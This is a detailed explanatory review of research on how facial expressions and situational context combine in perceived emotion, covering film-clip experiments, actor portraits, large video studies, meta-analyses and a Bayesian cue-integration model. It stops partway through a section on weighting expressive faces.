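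*Reexamining the Kuleshov effect* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews attempts to repeat the demonstration, which have had mixed results. In 1992 Prince and Hensley cut from an actor's neutral face to soup, a coffin or a child and back again, and most viewers saw no emotion in the face. But each viewer judged only one sequence, and participants already knew about the effect. In 2016 Barratt and colleagues used more sequences and found that neutral faces looked most negative with sad scenes and most positive with scenes of desire. In 2018 Ildirar and Ewing found that experienced film viewers connected the face with the scene, but people watching film for the first time did not. The effect therefore seems to depend partly on knowing how films work.

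Cao and colleagues made their own sequences with a professional director. They filmed 30 actors with neutral faces and 30 scenes that were frightening, neutral or happy, and matched the backgrounds so that the actor seemed to be looking at the scene. Each sequence showed the face for two seconds, the scene for four and the face again for two. Fifty-nine viewers then rated the face from −1 (fearful) to 1 (happy). The average rating was −0.45 with frightening scenes, 0.07 with neutral ones and 0.27 with happy ones.

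The experiment had two weaknesses. Each actor appeared with only one kind of scene, so the researchers were comparing different faces. However, 12 people had rated the three groups of faces as equally neutral beforehand. The scenes also ran in order from frightening to happy or the reverse, so viewers may have guessed what the researchers expected.

Szaszkó and Loebus used the same faces with every kind of context and found that context had almost no effect. Thirty-two students rated a still picture, then watched a video of a neutral face and rated the face's valence from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.98 after positive pictures and 3.87 after negative ones. Context had no detectable effect on which of five emotion labels the students chose.

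Ratings in positive and negative contexts differed by about 36 percent of the scale in the first experiment and 2 percent in the second. The difference was probably smaller in the second because the students had no reason to connect the face with the picture. The actors looked straight into the camera, the students rated the picture before they saw the face, and the instructions did not mention any link. In the first experiment's film sequences, the actor appeared to react to something nearby. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove this explanation, but it suggests that viewers use context when they think the person is responding to it, and largely ignore an emotional picture that merely comes before the face.

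### Rating a person nobody can see

If context only helped people choose between interpretations of a face, it would be of little use when the face is hidden. Zhimin Chen and David Whitney tested this in experiments published in 2019. *The Role of Visual Context in Emotion Recognition* (Chen, 2020) describes the experiments in full.

In the first experiment, 65 people watched 13 silent clips from Hollywood films, about 47 minutes in total. Each clip showed two people interacting, one of whom the researchers named as the target. On first viewing, participants moved a mouse over an on-screen grid to rate the target's valence and arousal from moment to moment. Thirty-two participants saw the whole frame, while for the other 33, a heavy blur hid the target's face and body throughout. In one clip, this second group rated a policeman hidden by the blur while they watched the woman driver he was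 dealing with.

The average ratings of the hidden targets closely followed those from viewers who saw everything, with correlations of 0.76 for valence and 0.73 for arousal (1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship). Viewers who could not see the target also agreed with one another. The correlation between two such viewers was about 60% of the correlation between one person's ratings of the same clip on two occasions, which the researchers used as the upper limit on agreement.

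Viewers might have rated the other person in the scene instead of the hidden one, since people who interact often share a mood. To check, the researchers also collected ratings of the other person and statistically removed their influence. The remaining correlation for the hidden target was 0.35, so viewers had evidently used more than the other person's mood. This is a strict test because it removes information from the other person's reactions, which are a legitimate part of the context.

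### What context adds to the face and body

The first experiment shows what people can do without a face, but a recognition system usually has one. For the second experiment, Chen and Whitney therefore measured what context adds when the face and body are visible. They used 12 new Hollywood clips and four versions of each:

- the whole picture;
- the target's face and body with the context hidden;
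- the context with the target hidden;
- the blurred target on a black background, to check whether its movement or colour gave anything away.

About 50 people rated each version. The researchers then used linear regression to predict the ratings of the whole picture from the ratings of the other three versions. All three together explained 89 percent of the variance, meaning the ups and downs in the whole-picture ratings. The unique share of context is the part of this that disappears when the context ratings are left out:

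unique share = (variance explained by all ratings − variance explained without context) ÷ variance explained by all ratings

Context uniquely accounted for 14.6 percent of the explained variance, so leaving it out would lower the variance explained from 89 percent to about 76. The face and body uniquely accounted for 20.5 percent, so leaving them out would lower it to about 71. The difference between the two shares was not statistically significant. The blurred shape contributed only 1.5 percent.

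Context therefore provides some information that the face and body lack, but much of what it provides is also available from them. Ratings based on the face and body shared 58.3 percent of the explained variance with ratings based on the context.

The 14.6 percent figure probably understates what is lost when a system crops a picture to the face. The researchers kept the face and body together, so they counted posture and gesture as part of the person. Cropping to the face removes these too, and the composites show that a clenched fist can change the emotion people see.

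Chen and Whitney also tested how quickly viewers use context. If people had to reason their way from the scene to the emotion, their ratings of a hidden person should lag behind their ratings of a visible one. The researchers shifted one set of ratings in time to find where it best matched the other, and found no delay, although they showed that this method could detect lags of less than a second. A further experiment used emotion categories, which distinguish emotions such as anger and fear that can have similar valence and arousal. Context determined the perceived category nearly as much and as often as the face and body did.

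### Staged scenes and natural ones

Composite photographs are an artificial test. Someone can look disgusted while raising a fist, but experimenters create such conflicts on purpose and show them repeatedly. The composites therefore show how people respond when face and body conflict, but they don't measure how often this happens. The large overlap in the film clips suggests that strong conflicts are uncommon, at least in films.

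Context may be more informative in films than in ordinary life, because directors choose the setting, the lighting and the other actors' reactions so that audiences will know what a character feels. Chen and Whitney reply that if background scenery can change what audiences perceive, this only confirms that people use it. This is a fair reply about whether people use context, but it does not settle how informative context is outside films.

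To address this, the researchers repeated the experiment with home videos and documentaries. They also tested clips in which the target was alone, so that viewers could not rely on anyone else's reactions. Twenty-five viewers watched each version of these clips.

| Clips | Unique share of context | Unique share of face and body |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Hollywood clips with two or more people | 14.6% | 20.5% |
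| 9 clips of one person alone, nearly all from Hollywood films | 14.4% | 20.5% |
| 13 home videos and documentaries | 23.2% | 17.8% |

Context contributed at least as much in the home videos and documentaries as in the films, so staging by film directors cannot explain the whole effect. The 13 clips are still not a random sample of everyday life, because the researchers took them from YouTube and chose only clips in which the characters' emotions varied over time. People also tend to film and upload weddings, contests and farewells, where the situation gives strong clues about what everyone is supposed to feel, while an hour at an office desk might offer far fewer.

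### Agreement is not felt emotion

Chen and Whitney use "accuracy" to mean how closely ratings of a hidden person matched the average ratings from viewers who saw the whole picture. They acknowledge that they had no absolute truth to compare these ratings with. The experiments therefore measured perceived emotion. Nobody asked the people in the home videos what they had felt. In the Hollywood clips, the characters' feelings are fictional, and the actors may have felt something else.

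Both groups of viewers could also make the same mistake. People expect mourners at a funeral to be sad, so if one mourner privately feels relief, viewers who can see the face and viewers who can't may both report sadness, and their agreement will count as accuracy. High correlations between the two groups can therefore reflect shared assumptions about situations as well as insight into a person.

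The same limit applies to the composites and stories, which have no correct answer. The woman in the restaurant, for example, is fictional, and the posed face is someone else's.

### People combine face and context differently

Averages over dozens of viewers hide differences between them. In *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, Ortega, Murai and Whitney (2025) compared two ways people might combine the face and body with the context. They analysed data from 944 participants, including those in the second and third of the 2019 experiments.

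The simpler model takes the average of the two ratings. The other, a Bayesian model, gives more weight to whichever source is less ambiguous. It measures ambiguity by the variance of viewers' ratings, or how widely they spread:

combined rating = w × face rating + (1 − w) × context rating

w = (1 ÷ face variance) ÷ (1 ÷ face variance + 1 ÷ context variance)

Suppose a woman at a funeral has a blank expression. In this invented example, viewers who see only her face and body rate her valence at 0 on average, with a variance of 0.4. Viewers who see only the funeral rate it at −0.6, with a variance of 0.1. The Bayesian model weights each rating by the inverse of its variance, so the face and body get a weight of 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 10) = 0.2, and the predicted rating is −0.48. Simple averaging predicts −0.3.

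For group averages, the simpler model did as well as the Bayesian one or better. Ortega and colleagues then had 124 people rate the same videos with only the person visible, with only the context visible and with everything visible, and predicted each person's ratings of the full videos from their ratings of the two partial versions. For these individual predictions, the Bayesian model did better overall, with an average correlation of 0.596 against 0.589 for simple averaging. It also beat models that used fixed weights of 75 and 25 percent or switched between the two sources, but simple averaging fitted some people best.

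The Bayesian model's advantage was statistically reliable but very small. Using both sources made a bigger difference, since the face and body alone gave 0.548 and the context alone gave 0.478. The researchers also had to estimate ambiguity from the whole group's ratings, so the model could not reflect what a particular person found ambiguous. All the participants were students at one university, and the study used only 35 clips.

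These individual correlations are much lower than the 0.73 to 0.88 in the 2019 experiments, which compared group averages. Averaging cancels out personal differences and unsteady mouse movements. The 2019 figures therefore measure how well a group can judge a hidden person, and one viewer would usually do worse.

The ability to use context may also vary with autistic traits. Ortega, Chen and Whitney (2023), in *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing*, gave people a hidden-person task with 34 videos and the Autism Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire about such traits. People with high scores on the questionnaire were worse at inferring emotion from context. A high score is not a diagnosis, so the result does not directly show how autistic people perform.

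These differences mean that developers have no single human method to copy. Two annotators may label the same face in the same scene differently because one relies more on the face and the other more on the scene. Averaging their labels hides this disagreement, which may be a useful sign that the case is ambiguous.

### What a recogniser would need

A recogniser that uses context must first identify which parts of the scene concern the person. Ortega and colleagues contrast someone at a loved one's funeral with a custodian who works at the funeral home. The coffin and flowers are in both pictures, but they are weak evidence of how the custodian feels. Szaszkó and Loebus found almost no effect in their experiment, which suggests that people also discount scenes with no apparent connection to the face.

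The system also has to consider more than one possible emotion for each face. Suppose a face is twice as likely to occur with disgust as with anger, and 12 times as likely to occur with disgust as with fear. The relative weights for disgust, anger and fear are then 12, 6 and 1. If a clenched fist multiplies the weight for anger by ten, the weights become 12, 60 and 1, and the probability of anger is 82 percent. If a cowering body instead multiplies the weight for fear by ten, the weights become 12, 6 and 10, and disgust remains the most probable emotion. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern in the 2008 experiment, where viewers easily mistook disgust for anger but not for fear. A system that kept only the label "disgust" for the face could not make this calculation.

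Multiplying the two sets of evidence in this way assumes that each emotion produces the display equally often in every situation. The frustrated students who smiled at a camera and the frustrated drivers who pressed their lips together show why this can fail. A recogniser can allow for such differences by using

P(state | display, situation) ∝ P(state | situation) × P(display | state, situation)

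where P means probability, the bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is what the hidden-face experiments measure in human viewers, an expectation based on the situation alone. The second lets the situation change how the system reads the facial cue itself. A system that scores the face separately and adds context afterwards usually replaces the second term with P(display | state), which is the same in the car and in front of the camera.

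The 2019 experiments offer some evidence that this refinement makes little difference. When Chen and Whitney let the effect of the face and body depend on the context, the variance explained rose only from 92 to 93.4 percent. Simply adding the two effects was nearly enough to predict average valence and arousal in their clips. But anger and disgust are both unpleasant, so a viewer's judgment could switch from one to the other without much change in valence. The face and the context also agreed most of the time, which left few cases where the refinement could help.

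That agreement also makes recognisers hard to test. In the Hollywood clips, the remaining ratings would still have explained about 71 percent of the variance without those based on the face and body, so a system could do well on similar clips while ignoring the person. Developers can use both manipulations to check what a system relies on. It is relying on the scene alone if its output never changes when they mask the person, and it is ignoring the context if its output never changes when they move the same face into different situations.

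## Actors' portraits and six million videos: how far faces follow situations

A recogniser that uses the situation to interpret a face needs information about which displays people make in which situations. Two large studies seem to disagree on this. Researchers who analysed portraits of professional actors concluded that displays of the same emotion vary too much to identify the emotion. Another team analysed six million online videos and concluded that particular displays accompany particular situations all over the world. The findings conflict less than the conclusions, because the first team examined what a single face reveals, while the second looked for patterns across millions of faces.

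### Portraits of 155 actors

For *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues used portraits from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who gave actors written scenes to perform. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his motorcycle. The researchers kept 604 of the 731 portraits, dropping those in which hands covered the face or the head was too tilted to code.

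The researchers had 839 people in the United States read the scenarios without the pictures and rate them for 13 emotions, to find out which emotion each scene called for. They assigned each scenario to the emotion with the highest median rating. Anger was the largest group, with 128 scenarios, and awe the smallest, with two. Three FACS coders recorded the action units by hand, because software had systematically miscoded some of them.

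The researchers then compared each portrait with the display that basic-emotion researchers propose for its emotion:

match score = 2 × number of AUs in both displays ÷ total number of AUs across the two

A score of 1 means that all the action units match, and 0 means that none do. One proposed display of happiness combines AU6, AU7, AU12, AU25 and AU26. An actor who showed AU6, AU12 and AU25 would score 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. An actor with raised brows (AU1 and AU2), a smile (AU12) and parted lips (AU25) would score 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44.

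The median match score was below 0.4 for nine of the 13 emotions. It was higher for awe (0.63, from only two portraits), happiness (0.50), fear (0.44) and surprise (0.44). Le Mau and colleagues call scores from 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, following a convention for describing how often a display occurs. But a match score measures how similar two displays are, so a median of 0.44 does not mean that 44 percent of the actors made the predicted face.

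The results for anger are easier to interpret. Actors scowled in about 30 percent of the anger scenarios, and half of all scowls came from other scenarios. Le Mau and colleagues call the second figure a 50 percent false positive rate, but it is a share of the scowls, so it does not give specificity in the usual sense. As a rough estimate, 30 percent of the 128 anger portraits is about 38 scowls, so about 38 more must have come from the other 476 portraits, or 8 percent of them. Specificity would then be about 92 percent and the likelihood ratio nearly 4.

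A scowl therefore raised the probability of anger from 21 percent, anger's share of the portraits, to 50 percent. The association is real, but in an office where people are angry 5 percent of the time, the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability only to about 16 percent.

Stronger emotion did not make the faces more typical. In the 444 most intense scenarios, the average match was 0.30, about the same as the 0.32 for all 604. The share of displays that appeared with the wrong emotion, averaged over nine emotions, rose from 58 to 77 percent. This fits the finding that tennis players' faces are hardest to read when emotion is at its peak. But the intense scenarios also evoked more emotions at once, so some "wrong" displays may have suited a second emotion in the scene.

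Le Mau and colleagues also looked for patterns that the 13 categories might hide. They grouped scenarios by their whole profile of ratings, so that a scene rated as both frightening and sad could be grouped with similar scenes. They tried every number of groups from one to 604 and chose the number that gave the best match between faces within a group. This produced 80 groups, of which 34 had a median match of at least 0.4. Only one of the 34 resembled the display proposed for a single emotion, which was fear, and another resembled a blend of fear and surprise. In one group the actors typically showed AU6, AU7 and AU12, as in a broad smile, for scenarios that readers had rated as happiness, interest, pride or surprise.

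The researchers suggest that actors made similar faces in these clusters because the situations were similar in detail. The evidence for this is weak because they chose the number of clusters to make the faces match. Also, 10 of the 12 best-matching clusters contained only two to four faces, so close matches could have arisen by chance.

In Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, Barrett, who worked on the study, said that if scowls had evolved to communicate anger, famous actors should scowl when portraying "anger and only anger". As the study describes it, the basic-emotion view she opposes is less demanding. It allows some variation and requires only that displays be regular enough for people to infer emotions from them confidently. At 50 percent for scowls, the portraits fail this easier test too.

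The portraits are still an unusual sample. The actors posed for an art book, and a photographer has reason to prefer a surprising face to a predictable one. Nobody measured what the actors felt. The photographs don't show the timing of expressions, and all the scenarios came from one English-speaking, North American setting.

### What the written scene added

Another 842 people rated the faces alone, and 845 rated each face together with its scenario. Le Mau and colleagues compared both sets of ratings with those from people who had only read the scenarios.

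The scenario predicted the combined ratings better than the face did, with median correlations of 0.84 for the scenario alone and 0.66 for the face alone. Ratings of the face and the scenario correlated at only 0.37, so people often inferred different emotions from the two. The scenario had the larger unique effect for every emotion except anger.

In the Hollywood clips from the hidden-person experiments, the face and body contributed at least as much as the context. The actor study gave context more of an advantage because Schatz's written scenes described what had just happened, and some even named an emotion. The researchers had also turned the still portraits grey and cropped them to the head and neck, so viewers saw no posture, gesture or movement. The figures therefore show how much a written explanation can outweigh a still face. A glimpse of someone's surroundings would probably have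 less influence.

### Faces in six million videos

For *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) worked with engineers at Google on public videos from 144 countries. They needed to measure both the facial displays and the situation in each video.

To identify facial displays, people first searched for clips likely to contain any of 28 kinds of expression. Annotators then watched each clip with one face highlighted and marked every expression they saw. Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* that the annotators were given no training or definitions, because the aim was to capture how an average person would perceive the face. The team then trained a neural network to predict the labels from the face in successive frames, and kept the 16 expressions it predicted best.

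A second network classified the situation by using each video's title, description and images to assign topics such as "wedding" or "fireworks". The team applied both networks to three million videos uploaded from mobile phones, which they expected to contain more natural behaviour than other uploads. Expressions that people associate with amusement were more common in videos of practical jokes, those associated with awe in videos of fireworks, and those associated with triumph in videos of sporting events.

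This result could have been circular, because a network with access to the images might label a video a practical joke because it contains a laughing face. The team therefore analysed another three million videos with a topic network that used only the text, and found the same associations.

To compare cultures, the researchers divided the world into 12 regions, calculated how strongly each expression correlated with each context in each region, and measured how similar these correlations were between regions. Cowen and Prasad report that 70 percent of the associations found in each region were shared across the world and that neighbouring regions tended to be more alike than distant ones. All 16 expressions had distinct associations that held across regions.

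Anwar writes in a University of California article that people from different cultures share about 70 percent of the facial expressions they use in response to different situations. The figure describes patterns of correlation, not the share of people watching fireworks who look awed or the chance that someone who looks awed is watching fireworks.

### Stable associations can be weak

Comparing correlations in this way shows whether regions have the same pattern but not how strong the pattern is. Suppose that three pairs of expressions and contexts have correlations of 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01 in one region, and 0.20, 0.30 and −0.10 in another. The two sets are perfectly correlated, although the associations in the first region are a tenth as strong.

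This study was large enough to detect associations that small, which ordinary studies could not. Three million videos divided equally among 12 regions would give each region 250,000, enough to estimate a correlation to within about 0.004. A correlation of 0.02 would be clearly different from zero but would explain only 0.04 percent of the variation.

An example with invented numbers shows what this means for a single face. Three regions each have 100,000 videos, 5,000 of which show sport, and a network counts the videos that contain a "triumph" display.

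| Region | Sports videos with the display | Other videos with the display | Likelihood ratio for sport | Share of displays that come from sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 (4%) | 950 (1%) | 4 | 17% |
| B | 300 (6%) | 1,425 (1.5%) | 4 | 17% |
| C | 100 (2%) | 475 (0.5%) | 4 | 17% |

Everywhere, the display is four times as common in sports videos as in other videos, so a researcher could fairly call the association universal. Yet at least 94 percent of sports videos do not contain the display, and someone who guessed "sport" on seeing it would be wrong 83 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about the same as the one for scowls and anger in the actors' portraits.

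Both teams can therefore be right about their data, and they disagree more about how to interpret it. Facial displays follow situations closely enough to form a pattern across millions of videos, but a pattern of this strength would leave any one face ambiguous. Keltner says in Anwar's article that the results support Darwin's theory that people everywhere express emotion in their faces. Le Mau and colleagues want to know whether an observer could name the emotion, which is a harder test.

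### Whether the networks inherited their labellers' assumptions

The names of the expressions in the video study came from the annotators, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt.

A wrong label would have a limited effect on the main finding. If annotators wrote "awe" for a face that people actually make when curious, that face would still be more common at fireworks in every region, and only the claim that it expresses awe would be wrong.

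A more serious problem arises if the situation influenced the labels. The annotators saw a highlighted face within a video, so a stadium may have led them to choose "triumph" for a face they would otherwise have called angry. The network analysed only the face, but it could still have learned to associate stadiums with triumph if faces there share visible features such as caps, face paint or floodlighting. It would then find more triumph at sporting events partly because the annotators expected it there. The text-only check does not rule this out, because it addresses only the possibility that the topic network used the face.

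Cowen and Prasad tested whether their network worked equally well for different demographic groups, and it performed consistently. However, the test images had similar expression labels, so the test could not reveal assumptions that both sets of annotators shared.

A later study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), tried to separate faces from their surroundings. The researchers, some of whom worked at Hume AI, asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate the expressions in 4,659 natural photographs, which produced 423,193 new pictures of similar expressions on different people. Participants also rated the expressions for 48 emotions and mental states in their own languages. The researchers then trained a network to predict each culture's ratings from facial movement while ignoring appearance and context,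 and used it to find 28 distinct dimensions of meaning.

The design makes it harder for a network to rely on a background such as a stadium or on a particular person's features. It may not remove context completely, since in an earlier experiment people who imitated tennis players' faces shifted their expressions towards the emotion shown by the body in the picture. The 28 dimensions also describe only perceived emotion.

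### Culture

Evidence on faces across cultures often has the same weakness. In the 1960s Ekman photographed the Fore people of Papua New Guinea during their daily lives and used what he knew of each situation to decide which emotion a face expressed. Barrett and colleagues report that when researchers later showed these pictures to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, the islanders chose Ekman's labels no more often than chance. They also read a wide-eyed, gasping face, the proposed display of fear, as a threat.

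*Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes a similar result from studies in which indigenous participants labelled faces in their own words. People in different cultures agreed on how pleasant and how agitated the person seemed, but not on specific emotions. The paper adds that cameras and better statistical methods might still detect differences that people miss, as they did between real and faked pain.

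In *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of how people produce expressions, rather than how they label them. They concluded that production is largely universal, with some cultural differences. Olympic athletes from different countries, for example, reacted to victory and defeat with similar expressions. But in one study, Japanese viewers of stressful films covered their reactions with smiles when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while Americans' expressions stayed the same.

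The evidence covers only part of the world. Many of the 21 studies compare North Americans or Europeans with East Asians. In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events.

People who can make a facial expression also don't necessarily make it when they feel the emotion. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* reports that participants could imitate photographs of all the standard displays, but when they responded to written scenarios, they clearly produced the expected display only for happiness and surprise.

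### How often the expected display accompanies a feeling

Neither the portraits nor the videos show how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face. The best summary of the evidence on that question is *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a meta-analysis of studies on happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, the full predicted display occurred in 13 percent of cases, or 23 percent when partial displays were counted. The link between emotion and predicted display was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

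The 2019 review used an earlier version of this analysis, which covered 47 studies and 3,599 people and found an average of 19 percent, with a range of 15 to 25 percent for individual emotions. The average depends on which studies researchers include and how much of a display they require, but all the averages are below one in four. A program that requires the full display would miss about seven in eight emotional episodes.

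Durán and Fernández-Dols also found an average correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of a reported emotion and the intensity of its predicted display. If both follow a bell curve, then in about 60 percent of pairs of people, the one with the stronger display would also report the stronger emotion, compared with 50 percent by chance.

These figures depend on imperfect measures of emotion. Barrett and colleagues point out that every available measure involves human judgment, whether the participant's report, an observer's opinion or the experimenter's belief that, for example, snakes cause fear. Random errors in these measures make a correlation look weaker than it is. If repeated measurements of the face and of the feeling each correlated at only 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.30 would correspond to about 0.43 without that error.

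### The reply from the basic-emotion side

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues that the same meta-analysis strongly supports the basic-emotion view. It calculates that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 percent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology.

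This is good evidence that faces and feelings are related, but it doesn't do much to support emotion recognition. An effect can be large for social psychology and still leave most individual cases uncertain. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation. Dawel and colleagues describe general agreement that some displays accompany certain emotions more often than chance, but they call the relationship weak and variable.

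The reply also objects to the exclusion of two kinds of studies from the meta-analysis's main analyses of happiness: studies of amusement and studies that compare the same person at different times. The second exclusion matters because some people are much more expressive than others. A reserved woman may barely smile at her happiest, while her neighbour grins at small pleasures. Comparing the two would suggest that smiles reveal little about happiness, even if each always smiles more when she is happier.

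Tennis players illustrate the stronger link within a person. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, the intensity of players' feelings during real matches correlated with the intensity of their expressions at 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. By the same calculation as before, in about 70 percent of pairs of moments, the one with the stronger expression would also have the stronger feeling. Players rated their own expressions, which may exaggerate the link, but outside coders found a similar one. After won points, the odds of a visible expression rose by a factor of 2.11 for each one-unit increase in positive feeling when players judged the expression, and by 1.95 when coders did.

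These results concern positive and negative expressions in general, so they do not show that anger or pride has its own facial expression. They do suggest that a system might perform better if it took into account how a particular person usually behaves.

Basic-emotion theorists also reply that six emotions are too few. If "happiness" includes amusement, relief and pride, its displays will vary. Manokara and colleagues tested this with the recordings in which Dutch speakers recalled 22 positive emotions. For seventeen of the emotions, at least one facial movement was more common than in the recordings as a whole. Raised chins were more common with determination, and raised brows with hope. Smiling was a distinguishing feature of only eight.

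The differences were small. Smiles were 21 percent more likely in amusement than across all 22 emotions. If the emotions were equally common, seeing a smile would raise the probability of amusement from 4.5 to 5.5 percent. Using more emotion categories can therefore explain some of the variation in faces while making the emotion harder to identify, because there are more candidates. Manokara and colleagues note that contrasts with negative emotions would probably be larger. Their software also limited the test, since only ten of its 25 facial measurements agreed well enough with a human coder.

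Awe was one of the five emotions without a distinctive movement, although the video study had linked an "awe" expression to fireworks. Keltner, who worked on that study, argues that the face is only part of the display. In *The expression of awe*, Keltner and Monroy (2026) describe a coordinated pattern of mouth and gaze activity, brief vocal sounds and an upward turn of the head, which is universal to some degree. A study that codes only a few facial movements could miss this pattern. But if an emotion is recognisable only with voice and head movement included, a program that receives a cropped, silent face cannot recognise it either.

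### Whether the experiments produced real emotion

Low rates of facial display could also mean that the experiments provoked little emotion. A short film may make viewers slightly sad, or sad and bored at once, and they may report sadness because the questionnaire includes a question about it.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Winning a judo fight is not a weak stimulus, but Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies in which only eight of 55 winners and 25 of 119 showed a Duchenne smile. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the athletes' self-reported happiness did. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* cites a 2021 experiment in which sad films made people report more sadness without making their faces sadder.

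*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports that many participants in simulated automated driving showed no detectable facial reaction despite strong discomfort. Changes in the electrical conductance of their skin were a more reliable indicator, so the evidence of discomfort did not rest on self-reports alone. However, the software was designed to detect whole emotions and may have missed small facial movements, and repeated exposure to the same scenario may have dulled people's reactions.

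Knowing the situation can be more useful than seeing the face. *FRAME VR* (2026) showed 14 film clips to 45 adults, who reported their emotions after each one. A program given only the timeline of the films was better at naming the emotion than one that used facial movements. The comparison favoured the timeline because the researchers had chosen each clip to provoke a particular emotion and had asked viewers to hide their feelings, as they might in public. A program would have much less useful information about the situation if someone were watching a film whose emotional effect was unknown, or reacting to another person.

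## Combining face and situation in a split-or-steal game

A program that uses both a face and a situation to judge emotion needs a rule for combining them. In 2025, Bin Han and Jonathan Gratch of the University of Southern California tested one on people playing a game for lottery tickets. Their paper, *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, starts from a psychological theory of how observers judge emotion and adds a weight that makes expressive faces count for more.

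### The game and its three sets of labels

The split-or-steal game in *How Expression, Context and Perspective Determine Judgments of Emotion* (Han, Hoegen and colleagues, 2025) is based on the British television show *Golden Balls*. In each of ten rounds, two players secretly choose to split or steal ten lottery tickets. If both split, they get five each. If only one steals, that player takes all ten, and if both steal, they get one each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because a player always gets more tickets by stealing, whatever the other does, but both get fewer if they both steal than if they both split. The players can see each other on video but cannot talk.

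Han and Gratch used 100 seven-second clips of players learning the outcome of a round. The four possible outcomes were that both players split, the player on screen stole while the partner split, the player on screen split while the partner stole, or both stole. Han, Yau and colleagues (2024) had picked the clips for an earlier study, *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models*, using software to find the 25 most expressive reactions to each outcome.

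Online annotators judged the player's emotion under three conditions:

- **Face only:** they watched the clip and knew nothing about the game.
- **Situation only:** they read the rules and one of the four outcomes, and predicted how the player would feel.
- **Both:** they learned the rules and the outcome and watched the clip.

Twenty people judged each clip, choosing among joy, anger, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust and neutral. The share who chose each label can serve as its probability. If 12 of the 20 chose joy, for example, joy has a probability of 0.6. Han and Gratch also used valence ratings on a five-point scale.

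Annotators interpreted players' faces differently when they knew the outcome. When they saw only the face, they chose joy 71 percent of the time if both players had split, and still 45 percent of the time if both had stolen. People who only read that a player had been cheated mostly expected sadness (32 percent) or anger (29 percent), but those who also saw the player's face most often chose surprise (33 percent) or joy (32 percent).

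Knowing the outcome also made annotators agree less. A majority chose the same label for 80 percent of the cheated players' clips when they saw only the face, but for 24 percent when they also knew the outcome. Han and Gratch therefore scored programs on how closely they reproduced the full distribution of labels, not just the most common one.

### Bayesian cue integration

The theory comes from Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, who modelled how ordinary people reason about emotions. They assumed that observers think of situations as causing emotions, and of emotions as causing facial expressions. If c is the situation, e the emotion and f the face, the probability of all three together is

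P(c, e, f) = P(c) × P(e|c) × P(f|e)

An observer who knows the situation and sees the face wants the probability of each emotion. P(c) is the same for every emotion, so it can be left out:

P(e|c,f) ∝ P(e|c) × P(f|e)

The last term is the probability of this particular face given an emotion, which is hard to ask people about. Bayes' rule replaces it with P(e|f) × P(f) ÷ P(e). P(f) is also the same for every emotion, which leaves

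P(e|c,f) ∝ P(e|f) × P(e|c) ÷ P(e)

This formula is called Bayesian cue integration. The face-only labels give P(e|f), and the situation-only labels give P(e|c). P(e) is the prior, or how common the emotion is in general. Both probabilities already reflect the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice. Dividing by P(e) corrects for this.

The formula assumes that face and situation are independent given the emotion, so an angry person who has just been cheated in a game would be as likely to smile as an angry person in a traffic jam. The frustrated students and drivers made different faces, which suggests that this assumption is often false.

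Suppose a player smiles after being cheated. In this invented example, annotators who see only the face give joy a probability of 0.6, anger 0.1 and neutral 0.3. Those who know only the situation give joy 0.1, anger 0.6 and neutral 0.3. If the three emotions are equally common, we can combine the ratings by multiplying the two probabilities for each emotion, which gives 0.06, 0.06 and 0.09. Dividing each by their total of 0.21 gives joy 0.29, anger 0.29 and neutral 0.43. Neutral is now the most probable, although neither group rated it highest, because both groups thought it fairly plausible.

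The prior can change this result. If joy, anger and neutral made up 60, 10 and 30 percent of all reactions, dividing the products by these priors would give 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. These are the same probabilities as the situation alone gives, so the face would add no information. Han, Yau and colleagues did not calculate P(e). They rescaled the products to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that all seven labels are equally common. Han and Gratch report no estimate of P(e) either. Since joy was the most common face-only label in these clips, both studies may have overestimated joy.

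Ong and colleagues tested the formula on 465 people, who watched a character spin a wheel for money and rated the character's emotions. On each trial, they saw the outcome, one of 18 computer-generated faces, or both. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the ratings people gave when they saw both, compared with 0.73 for predictions from the face alone and 0.69 for the outcome alone. Because the researchers paired faces and outcomes at random, the experiment could not show how well the formula works when people's expressions depend on their situation.

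### Giving expressive faces more weight

The original formula already gives more influence to whichever source is more definite. If annotators split their answers evenly among all the labels for a face, multiplying by those probabilities changes nothing, so the result depends only on the situation. Han and Gratch suspected that expressive faces have influence beyond this because they attract attention.

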